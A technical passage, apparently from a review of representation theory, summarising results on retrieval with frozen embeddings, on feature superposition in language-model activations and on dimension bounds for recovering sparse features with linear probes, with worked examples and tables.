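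Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested how well document vectors can support retrieval separately from how well the model uses them. They froze the document vectors of two embedding models and used the known correct answers to search for the best query vector for each query. This is the same as fitting a reward head that ranks each relevant document above each irrelevant one. The query vectors they found reached at least 95% recall on nearly all of 20 data sets, while the models' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50%, even after fine-tuning.

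The high ceiling is weak evidence that the document vectors are good, because random ones could also reach it when few documents are relevant. In 768 dimensions, the sum of two random document vectors of length 1 scores about 1 on both documents and rarely above 0.25 on any of 50,000 others. It is more informative that the models fall far short of the ceiling. On LIMIT, a fine-tuned Qwen3 model retrieved every relevant document for its training queries but only 6.8% for new queries, even though all of those documents had appeared in training. A fine-tuned model with several vectors per text retrieved 99.8% for new queries.

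Wikum and colleagues also prove that such learning can be intractable. They construct a task that a small network could solve perfectly, but any learner restricted to aggregate statistics of the training data needs exponentially many steps to do better than chance. Whether real queries resemble that task is unknown.

### More features than dimensions

Language models probably track far more features than they have dimensions. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which each feature has its own direction but the directions are not all at right angles. Superposition works if few features are active at once.

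Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, and each feature has a head that reads along its direction. If one feature is active, its head scores 1 and the other two score −½. If two are active, their heads each score ½ and the third scores −1. A threshold of ¼ gives the right answer in both cases. But if all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when none are active.

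Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how far this can go. They assume that the activation vector of an input is exactly

$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,a_i ,$$

where z_i is the strength of feature i, between −1 and 1, and a_i is its direction. At most k of the m strengths are non-zero for any input. A linear probe b_i must recover each strength with an error below ε, for every possible combination of k active features. They prove that the number of dimensions this requires lies, up to constants that depend on ε, between

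$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k^2\log m .$$

The lower bound also assumes that m is large compared with k³/ε². For a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The upper bound uses random directions, with each coordinate set to +1/√d or −1/√d by coin flip. Each probe reads along its own feature's direction. The probability that two directions have an overlap (dot product) larger than μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Summing this bound over all pairs shows that some choice of directions keeps every overlap within μ, as long as the number of features m is at most e^(dμ²/4). The k active features then change any probe's reading by at most kμ through overlap, so μ = 1/(2k) is small enough to distinguish a yes/no feature's 1 from its 0.

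| Features active at once, k | Features guaranteed to fit in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 2 trillion |
| 4 | about 9 million |
| 5 | about 28,000 |
| 6 | about 1,200 |

With six active features, this guarantee is worse than using 4,096 directions at right angles, which never interfere.

The lower bound shows that choosing the directions better would not help much. The products b_i·a_j form an m × m matrix whose rank is at most d and whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. A 2003 theorem by Alon implies that, if d is too small, any sizeable group of features includes a pair that interferes noticeably. With so many interfering pairs, some probe must respond to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so the probe's reading is wrong on an input with those k features active. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for yes/no features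 read with a threshold, so adding a bias or a standard activation function to the probe doesn't avoid it.

Like Häberle and Bölcskei's capacity for sparse data, the guarantee covers even the worst combinations of active features. Typical combinations interfere much less, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. With random directions and k active yes/no features, the interference is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √(k/d). For 40 active features in 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.1, so a threshold of ½ is five standard deviations away. With a million features, the probes would make about one error every five inputs. If occasional errors are acceptable, a model can therefore have about ten times as many features active as the worst-case guarantee allows.

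### What linear storage costs

The bound of 2k+1 for sparse tables is compatible with the factor of k² in Garg and colleagues' result, because their result assumes that an input's vector is the sum of separate vectors for its features. Swapping the rows and columns of a table leaves its sign rank unchanged, so 2k+1 dimensions are also enough if each input has at most k active features, however many features there are. In that arrangement, the features sit at points on a line and the input's vector contains the coefficients of a polynomial, so it isn't a sum of feature vectors.

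| How the input's vector is formed | How the features are read | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freely chosen | Linear head, any margin | 2k+1 |
| Freely chosen | Linear head, close to the best margin | Proportional to k log(m/k) |
| Sum of feature directions | Any method | Proportional to k log(m/k) is enough |
| Sum of feature directions | Linear probe | Between (k²/log k) log(m/k) and k² log m, up to constants |

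The third row is a standard result of *compressed sensing*, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements by searching for the simplest explanation. A linear probe cannot do this search, so a linear head may be unable to recover features that are stored as directions and are fully recoverable by other methods.

A feature can also be stored along one direction and read along another. Suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). A probe for "cat" must be unaffected by "happy", so it reads along (1, −1). For the same reason, the probe for "happy" reads along (0, 1). Garg and colleagues show that, in extreme cases, a feature's probe can be almost perpendicular to its storage direction. So a probe's weight vector may not be the right direction to add to the activations to produce the behaviour.

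Real activations may not be exact sums, and nobody knows k for a language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) starts from nearly the same assumption and asks whether the list of features is unique. It proves that if the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, any shorter list must sometimes use at least twice as many features to describe an input. Garg and colleagues also point out that a following layer with d₂ neurons amounts to only d₂ linear probes, so it cannot read millions of stored features individually.
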